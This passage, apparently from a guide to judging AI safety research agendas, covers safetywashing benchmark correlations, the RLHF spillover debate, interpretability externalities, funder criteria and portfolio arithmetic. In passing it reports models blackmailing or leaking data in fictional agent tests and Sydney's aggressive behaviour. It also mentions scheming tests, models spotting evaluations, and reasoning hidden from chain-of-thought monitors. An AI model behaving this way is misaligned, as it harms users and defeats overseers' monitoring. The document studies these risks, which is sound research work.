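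One critic compared the form to the safety questionnaires that psychology students complete before an experiment. Most students kept to their plans and adjusted their answers just before the deadline. The critic had spent about two years building a platform for forecasting AI, and had stopped because the work didn't seem to matter for alignment. Yet a forecasting paper had included a completed form that linked it to existential risk through better political decisions. The critic thought that almost any AI paper could claim to help at that level of abstraction, and that widespread use of the form would encourage empty claims about safety.

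A colleague of Hendrycks replied that researchers already make such claims to funders in conversation, where nobody else can check them. A written answer is at least specific enough to criticize. The colleague shared some of the worry about making the form compulsory at every conference, but not about requiring it from people who want safety funding. Requiring it only from them seems a reasonable compromise, if someone reads the answers and challenges them. The red-teaming answer is probably the best place to start, because researchers who name only a far-fetched danger may not have looked very hard.

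### Safetywashing

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024), the best-known attempt to measure the problem across the whole field, tested whether common safety benchmarks measure anything other than general capability. The title refers to presenting capability improvements as progress on safety.

They collected scores for 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, logic and general knowledge. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means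 they are unrelated, and −1 means they are reversed.

The table shows some of the results. A higher safety score always means a safer model.

| Safety benchmark | What it covers | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, used in oversight experiments | 0.78 |
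| Calibration error | Knowing how likely an answer is to be right | 0.20 |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting harmful requests | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| Biosecurity part of WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely tracked capability. Small differences in scoring could greatly change the correlation. The Brier score, another measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy because it also rewards correct answers.

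They recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also report its correlation with capability. If a property reliably improves as models grow, they suggest, safety researchers should usually work on problems that growth won't fix. They also warn that researchers have an incentive to describe capability work as safety work when they apply for grants.

These correlations compare models, not research methods, so an evaluator can easily read too much into them. A technique could raise a model's TruthfulQA score without making it better at anything else. A low correlation also doesn't mean work on the benchmark has no spillover. Better resistance to jailbreaks wouldn't raise a capability score, but it could make a product saleable.

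#### Later results

The models in the 2024 analysis are now old, and newer work supports only part of it. Desai and colleagues, who compared 56 benchmarks, found that benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with each other. Refusal benchmarks were an exception. These findings held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones. They conflict with the results of Ren and colleagues in some areas, such as bias, where the 2024 paper found mostly low correlations.

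Results from tests of AI agents are less consistent. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the general knowledge of up to 22 models with their behaviour. More knowledgeable models completed more ordinary tasks (a correlation of 0.60), but they were somewhat more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 with safe behaviour). Knowledge hardly predicted resistance to jailbreaks (0.08). *PropensityBench* (2025) likewise reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between general ability and safety.

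Wang and colleagues also show how unstable such figures can be. When they expanded the set to 40 models, the correlation of −0.44 shrank to −0.16. An apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, vanished with 18. A quarter of randomly chosen groups of seven had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. An applicant who finds no correlation between a benchmark and capability in half a dozen models therefore has only weak evidence that the two are unrelated.

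*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) uses Ren and colleagues' 2024 data and code to compare benchmarks that don't simply track capability. The three jailbreak tests correlated strongly with each other, but many of the other pairs had very low correlations. Removing capability from the measurements therefore didn't leave one common quantity that could be called safety.

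### The dispute over human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the most disputed case. Paul Christiano and his colleagues at OpenAI worked on it between 2017 and 2020 because they wanted to study harder alignment problems, and it later became part of ChatGPT. Christiano defended the work in 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, and a long argument followed in the comments.

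The team published its first results in 2017 and finished its first language-model project in 2019. Some members then began applying the method to OpenAI's products and became a separate team, so product work gained people as well as a method. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. According to OpenAI's list of models, it trained one GPT-3.5 model, text-davinci-002, on examples of good answers, and used reinforcement learning for the next, text-davinci-003, which came out just before ChatGPT.

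We can only guess what would have happened without the safety team. Christiano thinks that simpler methods, such as training a model to imitate good dialogues, would have worked nearly as well, and that someone would eventually have developed RLHF. He attributes ChatGPT's success mostly to its convenient chat interface and to the public not having noticed how good language models had become. He argues that people would have noticed anyway, probably when GPT-4 was released. He also thinks that slowing AI by keeping it less useful would cause problems later, because people would underestimate what models could do and progress would then be faster and more abrupt.

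On the benefit side, Christiano says that it is hard to study the failures of a basic method nobody has built, and that more ambitious proposals, including debate, use the same technical ingredients. But he doesn't think all work on RLHF counts as alignment research, and he wants each project to show that it addresses an important failure.

Christiano's main critic thought RLHF was almost the only real difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as about $10 billion of investment. The critic said that by the time ChatGPT came out, Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused lab that had built a similar training process, and many of the same people worked there. The critic took this as a sign that RLHF had not been inevitable. Christiano replied that the underlying models had also improved a great deal since GPT-3.

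Christiano and his critic disagreed less once they used numbers. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion on a very broad definition, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano was willing to accept that, and guessed that such an increase would bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks. He estimated that the whole ChatGPT release brought it forward by one to four weeks, and his own work on RLHF and early language models by a few days. The critic thought that money attracted by ChatGPT would be three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards AGI.

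The closest thing to a natural experiment was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which became notorious in early 2023 for aggressive behaviour. The critic believed that Microsoft had used the next-best alternative to RLHF and got a product it couldn't sell. If so, RLHF was commercially very important, but this relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained the model. Another commenter pointed to CharacterAI, whose role-playing chatbots impressed people and seemed to rely mostly on prompts and examples, although the company might have used RLHF too.

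If it is completely true that RLHF would have happened anyway, then so would its safety benefits, as another commenter noted. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, and in a different way, still matters. That is right, but it applies equally to the harm. An evaluator should estimate how much earlier the method arrived and use the same figure for both the benefits and the harms.

### Interpretability and new architectures

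The concern about interpretability is that explaining how a network works may show others how to build a better one. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* cites *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), a paper about the H3 language-model architecture, as a real example.

The inventors of H3, a language model architecture, said that Anthropic's research on induction heads had inspired them. Induction heads are parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came after it. Anthropic's researchers had argued that these parts might explain much of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. A transformer uses attention to compare every piece of text with every other piece, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. H3 replaces most of the attention with a state space model, which carries a running summary forward as it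 reads, so doubling the length only slightly more than doubles the computation. Hyena, a later architecture that built on H3, also drew on the induction heads research.

There is good evidence that the architects read the safety research and used it to think about what their models lacked, but much less that the new architectures depended on that research. One researcher in the discussion said that other inventors had credited interpretability before, but none of their ideas had contributed to the best models. Most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks stop helping once the networks are large enough.

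That argument became weaker about a year later with Mamba, another state space model whose inventors cited interpretability. Mamba trained as efficiently as good transformers and needed much less compute to generate text. One researcher, who had previously thought such advances very unlikely to improve the best models, called this line of work the strongest argument that interpretability has real capability spillovers. But the researcher doubted that interpretability deserved much of the credit, since people had long studied models on simple artificial tasks. Another reader thought that state space models could have reached the same point without interpretability, and that citing it as an inspiration doesn't show how much it contributed. The leading language models still use transformers, so any acceleration through this route has probably been modest so far.

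In the discussion, a pessimist argued that anyone can use an interpretability finding for either safety or capability, and that most findings will end up helping capability because capability work is easier and more people do it. The reply was that capability work might be easier because there are many ways to do it, in which case one more adds little, while one good finding could matter enormously for alignment if there are hardly any ways to make progress on it. This reply is fair in principle, but nobody offered data to settle the question.

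Spillovers are easier to estimate for a specific finding than for the field as a whole. If the designers of a new architecture chose a component because of the finding, and had no other reason to choose it, the spillover is probably real. If their paper mentions the finding only in its introduction, the finding may have been little more than encouragement.

### Is a good ratio enough?

Many researchers accept some spillover because they think their work advances safety more than it advances capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika partly agree, since they ask for a better ratio of safety to capability, but they prefer work with almost no spillover. They reject the claim that safety researchers need to advance capabilities to have something to study. They argue that plenty of neglected problems don't require it, and that the rest of the field will produce more capable models anyway.

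Nate Soares thinks the research does more harm than good in most such cases. In his view, people who say they get two units of alignment for one of capability are usually counting work that many people could do at once, while using up the time needed for work that must be done in sequence. He makes an exception for some theoretical research that might also advance capabilities, as long as researchers don't publish large advances that would bring AI sooner.

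One reader asked for numbers. This reader said that almost everything people do has some effect on timelines, and that other effects could easily be larger, such as how research changes the attitudes of the people who will build advanced AI. Another argued that only work on scaling up models really affects timelines, so research on prompts or interpretability hardly affects them.

In the RLHF debate, Christiano replies that safety researchers are a small share of the people working on AI and aren't trying to speed it up, so they should cause only a small part of total progress. This is more persuasive now that laboratories spend so much on capability. A $20 million safety agenda is only 0.01% of even the critic's lower figure of $200 billion for 2023. If the agenda sped up AI in proportion to its cost, each year of work would bring AI forward by less than an hour.

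But an idea's effect isn't proportional to its cost. A small team can find something that a laboratory then applies with thousands of times the team's budget. The argument is therefore strong for an outside group doing routine experiments, weak for one proposing a new training method, and weaker still for a safety team inside a laboratory, whose colleagues can adopt its ideas within days.

A more basic problem with the ratio is that safety and capability have no common unit. Gaining three points on a lie-detection benchmark and one point on a mathematics test doesn't mean that safety improved three times as much as capability. Even with a common unit, the difference between benefit and harm would matter more than their ratio. An agenda that removes 0.3 points of risk and adds 0.1 has a worse ratio than one that removes 0.05 and adds 0.01, but it reduces net risk five times as much.

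#### A break-even sum

An evaluator can avoid the problem by converting both effects into percentage points of catastrophic risk:

Net benefit = risk removed − (months of acceleration × risk added per month)

Suppose, for illustration, that each month of lost preparation adds 0.05 points of risk. An agenda that removes 0.1 points is then worth doing if it brings dangerous AI forward by less than two months (0.1 / 0.05).

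In the estimates from the RLHF debate, a few days of acceleration would add about 0.005 points, and four weeks would add just under 0.05. If the benefit was 0.1 points, RLHF was worth it on either estimate. If RLHF is instead assumed to be responsible for all of the extra $10 billion, multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by the critic's three to five gives three to ten weeks, or about 0.035 to 0.115 points. The harm is then greater than the benefit only at the very top of the range.

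The risk added per month matters just as much, and people disagree about it by more than a factor of ten. Someone who shares Soares's view of serial time might put it at 0.5 points, in which case the same agenda would break even at six days. Someone who thinks, as Christiano does, that most useful safety work will happen shortly before dangerous systems arrive might put it at 0.01 points, and the agenda would then break even at ten months.

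The estimated acceleration should be an average over possible outcomes, including unlikely ones. Soares notes that unusual research is less likely to affect timelines but could shorten them a lot, while mainstream research is more likely to have a small effect, because somebody else would often have had the same idea a few months later. A 1% chance of a 12-month acceleration averages 0.12 months, about the same as a 50% chance of a one-week acceleration. A theorist who says that a spillover is very unlikely therefore still needs to estimate how much it would shorten timelines.

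### Publish, delay, share narrowly or change the question

Researchers can change the size of a spillover after they have a result, and sometimes before they start the research. The table compares four choices for a hypothetical interpretability finding, using two of the values above for the risk added by each month of acceleration.

| Choice | Risk removed | Acceleration | Net benefit at 0.05 per month | Net benefit at 0.01 per month |
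|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish openly | 0.10 points | 1.5 months | 0.025 | 0.085 |
| Delay for a year | 0.07 points | 1 month | 0.020 | 0.060 |
| Share narrowly | 0.06 points | 0.3 months | 0.045 | 0.057 |
| Study another question | 0.04 points | 0.1 months | 0.035 | 0.039 |

Narrow sharing is best at the higher value and open publication is best at the lower one. The best option switches at about 0.033 points per month. Two careful people who agree on every fact about a finding could therefore reach different decisions about whether to publish it.

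Open publication lets other researchers check, learn from and build on the result. One participant in the interpretability discussion considered these benefits decisive, because the field is still far from producing anything dangerous and obstacles to sharing would be toxic to a young academic community. The participant also told junior researchers to worry less, since their first papers are unlikely to have much effect of any kind. That is probably good advice for most papers, but not for the rare one that shows how to train a model more cheaply.

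Delaying publication helps only if nobody else is about to find the same thing. It also postpones the safety benefit, which is a serious drawback if dangerous systems may be only two years away. A team can sometimes publish the safety result immediately and hold back a trick that makes training faster.

The pessimist in the same discussion suggested narrow sharing, in which sensitive findings go only to the alignment teams at AI laboratories and to outside researchers who agree not to pass them on. But these alignment teams work for companies that also build more capable models, so narrow sharing may give those companies a private advantage. Fewer outsiders will also be able to find mistakes in the work. Researchers who choose this option should settle in advance who may see the result and what they may use it for.

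Changing the question works best at the start of a project. In the series *Pragmatic AI Safety*, Hendrycks and his co-authors look for versions of research areas that have less spillover. They prefer to work on honesty, which means that a model says only what it believes, rather than truthfulness, which also requires its beliefs to be correct. Making a model more knowledgeable can make it more truthful, but it doesn't make it more honest. For similar reasons, they would rather teach models about lasting human values, such as wellbeing and friendship, than about which answers users like, because users like smarter models.

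Narrowing the research question doesn't remove every spillover. The same paper notes that lie detection might uncover knowledge hidden in a model, which developers could then use to improve the model's performance. It suggests studying the model's concept of truth instead of extracting what the model knows.

Research with little capability spillover can go unused because nobody wants the results. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend research on making models averse to gaining power, which would tend to make the models less capable. They admit that this could make the models less valuable, especially in war, and ask what military would want such a feature without an international agreement. If the chance of adoption falls from 0.5 to 0.1 as a result, the agenda loses 80% of its expected benefit, which could easily outweigh the harm it prevents by avoiding a spillover.

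## Comparing agendas and scoring them

An agenda can look good on all six questions and still be a poor choice, because the same money might reduce risk more if spent elsewhere. Comparing agendas also requires knowing how much work each one already gets.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

People who compare charitable causes often ask about importance (how much good it would do to solve the problem), tractability (how much progress extra effort would make) and neglectedness (how little effort the problem gets now). With suitable definitions, the three multiply to give the value of an extra dollar:

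Risk removed per extra dollar = (risk removed per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more effort) × (% more effort per extra dollar)

The factors are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. An important problem that nobody studies is still a bad choice if extra effort would achieve nothing.

The formula gives the value of the next grant, which can differ greatly from the value of the whole agenda. Suppose $20 million of work on agenda A will remove 1 percentage point of risk, and $5 million of work on agenda B will remove 0.1 points. A is ten times as valuable in total and 2.5 times as valuable per dollar. But if A's best ideas already have funding, another $1 million might remove 0.005 points if spent on A and 0.01 if spent on B. A new funder should then choose B.

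#### How crowding changes the answer

The next grant usually achieves less than earlier ones because other people are already doing the most promising work. In a simple model, each doubling of an agenda's staff adds the same benefit, V. Adding m people to an agenda that has n then gives:

Benefit = V × log₂((n + m) / n)

The table shows what three more researchers would add, using Arb Research's staff estimates.

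| Agenda | Current staff | Doublings from three more researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training | More than 500 | Less than 0.009 |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | 10–100 | 0.04–0.38 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 3 | 1 |

Three more people would double the staff of Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda but hardly change the number working on post-training. They would do more good in post-training only if doubling its staff were worth at least 116 times as much as doubling hers. Some people would accept that it is, since post-training shapes every leading model and Kosoy's mathematics may never apply to any of them.

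The figure of 116 depends heavily on who counts as staff. Arb Research says that more than 500 people work on post-training "in some sense", and companies would pay for much of that work anyway because it improves their products. If only 50 of these people study failures that could lead to a catastrophe, the figure drops to about 12. The estimates also date from late 2025 and count only people. Automated researchers now work on measurable alignment failures, so post-training is more crowded than the headcount suggests.

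Sources also differ in how they count staff. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the whole of technical AI safety at about 600 full-time staff, up from about 300 in 2022. Arb Research's figures for post-training and for safeguards such as jailbreak filters alone add up to at least 600. It is therefore safest to take both figures in a comparison from the same source.

An agenda may also have few staff because other researchers looked at it and decided it was hopeless. The doubling model can exaggerate what newcomers add to a tiny group, since they may need a long time to learn the mathematics and will take up the time of the few people who can teach it. Sometimes the model underestimates what a newcomer adds. If three theorists can't test their ideas without an engineer, hiring one may add more than the third theorist did.

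The theory of change already accounts for crowding by including the chance that nobody else would have produced the result. An evaluator who has multiplied by that chance shouldn't discount the agenda again for having many staff.

The value of a grant also depends on whether another funder would have made it. Suppose a grant to agenda B would remove 0.01 points of risk, but there is a 70% chance that a larger funder would have paid for the same work. If so, the grant frees the larger funder's money for whatever it supports next. If that would remove 0.004 points, the grant's expected value is about 0.006 points (0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.004). It can help to ask the larger funder about its plans before deciding.

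### What funders ask

Two large funders have published how they choose between proposals. Both judge individual projects rather than whole agendas, but their criteria show which of the six questions they ask in practice.

#### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project with a coalition of governments, charities and AI companies. UK AISI's *How to apply* gives five criteria:

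- **Relevance:** the proposal addresses a well-defined problem, preferably one of the fund's priorities.
- **Feasibility:** the objectives and methods are clear, and realistic for the time and budget.
- **Innovation:** the work goes beyond incremental improvements.
- **Actionability:** there will be tangible outputs and a way for them to reach the people who could use them.
- **Team and resources:** the researchers have the necessary expertise and can justify their budget.

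The first round drew over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and the coalition funded 60. At most about one in eight applications reached the shortlist, and about 60% of those received a grant.

UK AISI's Alignment Project did most of its selection when reviewers had the least information. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* limits the first-stage form to 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and 200 on the budget. The published timetable allowed one week between the deadline and the first results. Only shortlisted applicants got four weeks with a research sponsor, who helped them improve their plans and theory of change. A good researcher who was bad at explaining how the work would lower risk could easily have missed the shortlist and so never received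 that help.

About 40 shortlisted proposals got that help but no grant. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* page now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, so these proposals may have nowhere else to go. Another funder might find good projects among them, since they have already had one review.

The innovation criterion can undervalue replications, which are often neglected precisely because they aren't new. Cooney and colleagues, for example, found the error in an earlier lie-detection result by re-examining someone else's study.

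#### Schmidt Sciences

Schmidt Sciences lists six considerations for assessing proposals to its 2026 call: fit with its research agenda, scientific quality, potential impact, feasibility, the team's expertise and cost-effectiveness. To show potential impact, applicants need a plausible argument that success would meaningfully reduce risks from frontier AI systems. Grants last one to three years and are worth up to $1 million, or $1–5 million or more for ambitious projects that could change what the field believes is possible.

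It also gives four common reasons why proposals fail:

- They lack a core focus.
- They offer a tool, benchmark or evaluation without a credible argument that it is valid, including when developers optimise against it.
- They describe vague methods ("we will explore…") instead of particular experiments, analyses and baselines.
- They don't make clear what would happen if the project succeeded, or what people would learn if it failed.

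The last reason is unusual and useful, because it makes applicants think about failure before they have any results to defend.

#### What the criteria leave out

The table compares the published criteria with the six questions.

| Question | UK AISI | Schmidt Sciences |
|---|---|---|
| Does it deliver in time? | Only whether the project can keep to its own schedule | Only whether the scope suits the budget and duration |
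| Does it apply to the AI that gets built? | Not directly | Partly: the insight should generalise |
| Is it used? | Yes | Not directly |
| How much risk does it remove? | Not directly | Yes, though without asking for an amount |
| What is half of it worth? | No | Partly: what people learn from failure |
| What does it cost in faster AI? | No | No |

Neither funder asks when dangerous AI might arrive. This is less of a problem for short grants, and most Alignment Project grants last between six months and two years. But a project can finish on time and still be one small step in an agenda that needs another fifteen years. It would help to ask applicants what year a developer could start using the results if everything went well.

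The missing question about spillovers matters for at least one project the Alignment Project funded. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network during training, whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. They hope this will make the results of training easier to predict and steer. They will also test whether a change to the transformer's attention blocks can speed up training and improve performance. The safety benefits could outweigh the risk of faster training, and reviewers may well have discussed this, especially as each funder in the coalition can use its own criteria. But the published criteria don't require applicants to explain why that risk would be worth taking.

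Funders make some choices between agendas before anybody applies. In 2025, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, planned to spend roughly $40 million on technical safety research over five months. Its call for proposals listed 21 research areas and at first asked for only a 300-word expression of interest. Choosing the areas for such a list involves comparing agendas, so the list deserves at least as much scrutiny as the proposals.

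#### Adding or multiplying

Reviewers often score each criterion and add up the scores, which can hide a fatal weakness. Suppose one agenda has a 0.9 chance of being ready in time, 0.9 of applying to the AI that gets built and 0.05 of being used, while another has 0.5 for each. The first has the higher sum (1.85 against 1.5), but an agenda needs all three to deliver its full benefit. Multiplying gives the first a 4% chance of that and the second 12.5%. Adding makes sense only for separate benefits, such as a working safeguard and a useful dataset.

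### A ranking by experts

Funders can also ask experts to compare whole research areas. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security, and 53 took part. Respondents chose the categories they knew best. They then rated their agreement with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

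- **Importance:** "Resolving the core challenges of this sub-area and implementing the resulting solutions", as the survey put it, "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm meant the loss of more than 100 lives or an economic impact above $10 billion.
- **Tractability:** An "additional targeted investment of approximately $10 million over the next two years" in the area "would lead to significant, measurable advancements" on its underlying challenges.

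O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. They left out 29 areas with too few ratings and ranked the other 76. The table shows the six highest-ranked areas and three theoretical or long-term ones.

| Rank | Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
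| 2 | Tests of whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for scheming, persuasion, deception and situational awareness | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Tools for tracking what AI agents do | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Cyber evaluations | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
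| 32 | Debate | 4.10 (10) | 3.50 (10) | 14.35 |
| 39 | Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 13.81 |
| 59 | Embedded agency (how an agent can reason about a world that contains it) | 3.55 (11) | 3.09 (11) | 10.96 |

#### Three or four raters

Four of the top five areas had only three or four raters each. If one of the three people who gave the top area a 5 for importance had given it a 3, its score would have dropped to about 18.4, placing it sixth.

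Even the best-measured area, detecting hidden abilities, has an uncertain rank. Sixteen people rated it and agreed unusually well, but a rough calculation from the published variances gives its promise score a 95% range of about 17 to 20, which covers almost all of the top 15. The survey is better for separating the top of the list from the bottom than for ranking the areas near the top.

Some averages also hide disagreement among raters. They disagreed most about building verifiable and robust AI architectures, the area that includes Dalrymple's kind of work. Its average importance rating was 3.92, but the variance was 2.63, which is very high for a five-point scale, so some raters must have thought it vital and others nearly useless. A funder might learn more from finding out why they disagreed than from the average.

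#### Why evaluations do well

The tractability question is whether $10 million could produce measurable progress within two years. A team can build a new test of hacking ability in that time, but a theorist could spend both years discovering that a definition doesn't work, which may be progress but is hard to measure. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions put slow or expensive research at a disadvantage. For example, eliciting latent knowledge got the same importance rating (4.25) as quantifying cyber threats from advanced AI, but it ranked 39th rather than ninth because its tractability rating was one point lower.

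The importance question also favours practical work, though less obviously. An accident that kills 200 people and human extinction both count as severe harm, so research that could prevent only the accident can get the same top rating as research that could prevent both. Raters are also told to assume that somebody implements the solutions. This raises the scores of evaluations in particular, because a test lowers risk only if a developer acts on the result.

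But the wording doesn't fully explain why theoretical work scored badly. The importance question has no deadline, yet embedded agency averaged only 3.55 from 11 people who chose to rate theoretical work. Forecast timelines have also shortened since the survey closed in March 2025. Someone who expects dangerous AI in two or three years may think a two-year horizon is about right.

The highest possible promise score is only 25 times the lowest, but an additional researcher might easily be worth 100 times as much on one agenda as on another. So a funder shouldn't give the top area twice as much money as embedded agency just because its score is about twice as high.

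#### What the ranking leaves out

The survey has no separate question on neglectedness, although raters could consider crowding when judging what an additional $10 million would achieve. It also has no question on spillovers, but one respondent worried that forecasting new abilities, the top-ranked area, would help people build more capable AI and so offset the safety benefits.

O'Brien and colleagues were encouraged that 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable. But the respondents were mostly rating their own fields, which makes this weaker evidence than it sounds. Because the survey was anonymous, nobody can check how much they favoured their own work.

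Some of the ranking is also out of date. Respondents suggested 16 missing research directions, and new problems with reasoning models appeared soon after the survey closed. The more recent Singapore Consensus of July 2026 had over 100 contributors from 13 countries. In it, Bengio and colleagues prioritise evaluations that still work when a model recognises that it is being tested, safety methods for models that anyone can download, and ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI. But it lists agreed priorities rather than separate ratings, so it can't show how strongly the contributors disagreed.

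### How well reviewers agree

Panels that judge individual proposals also produce noisy scores. The best evidence comes from other fields, where researchers have given the same work to separate groups of reviewers.

In 2014, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, sent 166 papers to two independent committees. They disagreed about whether to accept roughly 26% of them. Each committee accepted a little under a quarter of the papers, so if they had chosen at random, they would have disagreed on about 35%. More than half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other.

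The conference repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* that the committees disagreed on 23% of papers. About half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had run the review process again. Their analysis suggests that accepting fewer papers would make the outcome more arbitrary, which is worrying for a fund that shortlists one applicant in eight.

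Grant reviewers did even worse in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018). In that study, 43 reviewers assessed 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health and showed no agreement on their quality. However, the agency had eventually funded all 25, so the reviewers were comparing applications that were all fairly good, and they might have agreed much more about bad ones.

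The 2014 papers suggest the same. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) followed them up and found that reviewers' scores did not predict how often the accepted papers were later cited. The scores did predict citations for rejected papers, which often appeared elsewhere. The paper concluded that the review process was good at identifying poor papers but not strong ones.

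Reviewers of safety research may agree even less, because they also disagree about how AI will develop. Someone who expects a sharp left turn and someone who expects gradual progress can score the same proposal very differently, even if both understand it correctly.

#### Small differences in score

Suppose two proposals get average scores of 7.2 and 6.9 out of 10 from three reviewers each, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard error of the difference is about 1.2 (1.5 × √(2/3)), four times the difference. With no other information, the chance that the higher-scoring proposal is really better is only about 60%. The funder would need around 200 reviewers for each proposal to distinguish the two with reasonable confidence.

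It makes more sense to treat such proposals as tied. The funder can reject clearly weak proposals, fund any that are far better than the rest, and choose from the middle group by other means. It could ask why reviewers disagreed, prefer the cheaper project, consider which proposal adds most to what it already funds, or even draw lots.

### When to fund a mix

Two agendas that depend on the same assumption are largely one bet. If the assumption is false, both fail, however different their methods look.

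Suppose a funder can support two of three agendas: monitoring chain-of-thought, building safety cases on written reasoning, and developing probes that read a model's internal activity. Suppose also that there is a 60% chance that AI systems will keep writing out their reasoning in readable text, and a 40% chance that the reasoning will move inside the network. The table gives invented chances of success.

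| Agenda | Readable reasoning (60%) | Hidden reasoning (40%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | 50% | 0% | 30% |
| Safety cases on written reasoning | 45% | 0% | 27% |
| Probes | 10% | 40% | 22% |

Probes have a lower chance when reasoning stays readable because developers would have less reason to adopt them. A funder who ranked the agendas separately would choose the first two. But suppose all three aim to catch the same dangerous behaviour, so that one success is enough. If success in one agenda is independent of success in another once we know which world we are in, the pairs compare like this:

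| Pair | Readable reasoning | Hidden reasoning | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and safety cases | 72.5% | 0% | 43.5% |
| Monitoring and probes | 55% | 40% | 49% |
| Safety cases and probes | 50.5% | 40% | 46.3% |

The best pair includes the agenda with the lowest individual score. Both pairs that include probes are better than the pair of top-ranked agendas, because a pair with probes could still work if the reasoning becomes hidden.

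With these figures, monitoring and probes are the better pair only if a second success is worth less than about half as much as the first. If each agenda removed a different risk, the funder could add the overall chances, and the two top-ranked agendas would come out ahead, 57 to 52. Variety has no value in itself, so it doesn't justify funding a poor agenda.

The better pair also depends on how likely each of the two worlds is. If one success is enough, monitoring and probes are the better pair only when the chance that reasoning stays readable is below about 70%. Someone who is 80% sure that it will should fund both agendas that depend on readable reasoning.

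#### Finding the shared assumptions

An evaluator can use the audit of what kind of AI each agenda needs to group agendas that would fail if the same assumption were false. Some shared assumptions aren't about the technology. A lie detector, an interpretability tool and a dangerous-capability evaluation use different methods, but all three fail if developers ignore their results. A funder with ten such projects might do better to spend some money on getting developers to act on the results.

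The range of subjects a portfolio covers is therefore a poor guide to how varied its assumptions are. UK AISI emphasises that its 60 projects span fields such as mathematics, economics and cognitive science. The three examples it describes do seem to depend on different assumptions. LawZero's Scientist AI needs people to adopt a less agentic kind of system, or at least to use one as a check on agents. A project by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris would design rules, incentives and limits on memory for AI systems, so it needs developers or governments to impose them. The Stanford optimiser has to work at scale and then replace the ones that developers already use. But projects from many disciplines could still share an assumption, such as having ten more years to finish the work.

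A small funder doesn't need a balanced mix of its own, because the mix across the whole field is what matters. If larger funders already pay for most of the useful work on written reasoning, a small one can put all its money into probes. In the example above, if monitoring is already funded, adding probes raises the chance of at least one success from 30% to 49%, while adding safety cases raises it only to 43.5%. This approach works only if funders know what the others support, and it can go wrong if several of them fill the same gap at once.

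## Two agendas evaluated from start to finish

An evaluator can combine the answers to the six questions in one estimate of how much an agenda changes catastrophic risk:

Net benefit = (T × A × U × R) + P − S

- T is the chance that the research succeeds and delivers in time.
- A is the chance that the result applies to the AI that gets built.
- U is the chance of counterfactual use, meaning that developers use the result and nothing else would have done the same job.
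- R is the risk removed if all of that goes well, in percentage points.
- P is the value of partial success, weighted by how likely it is.
- S is the cost of capability spillovers, also weighted by how likely they are.

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. Since nobody can measure these quantities, it is best to give each a low, middle and high value. The values below are illustrative.

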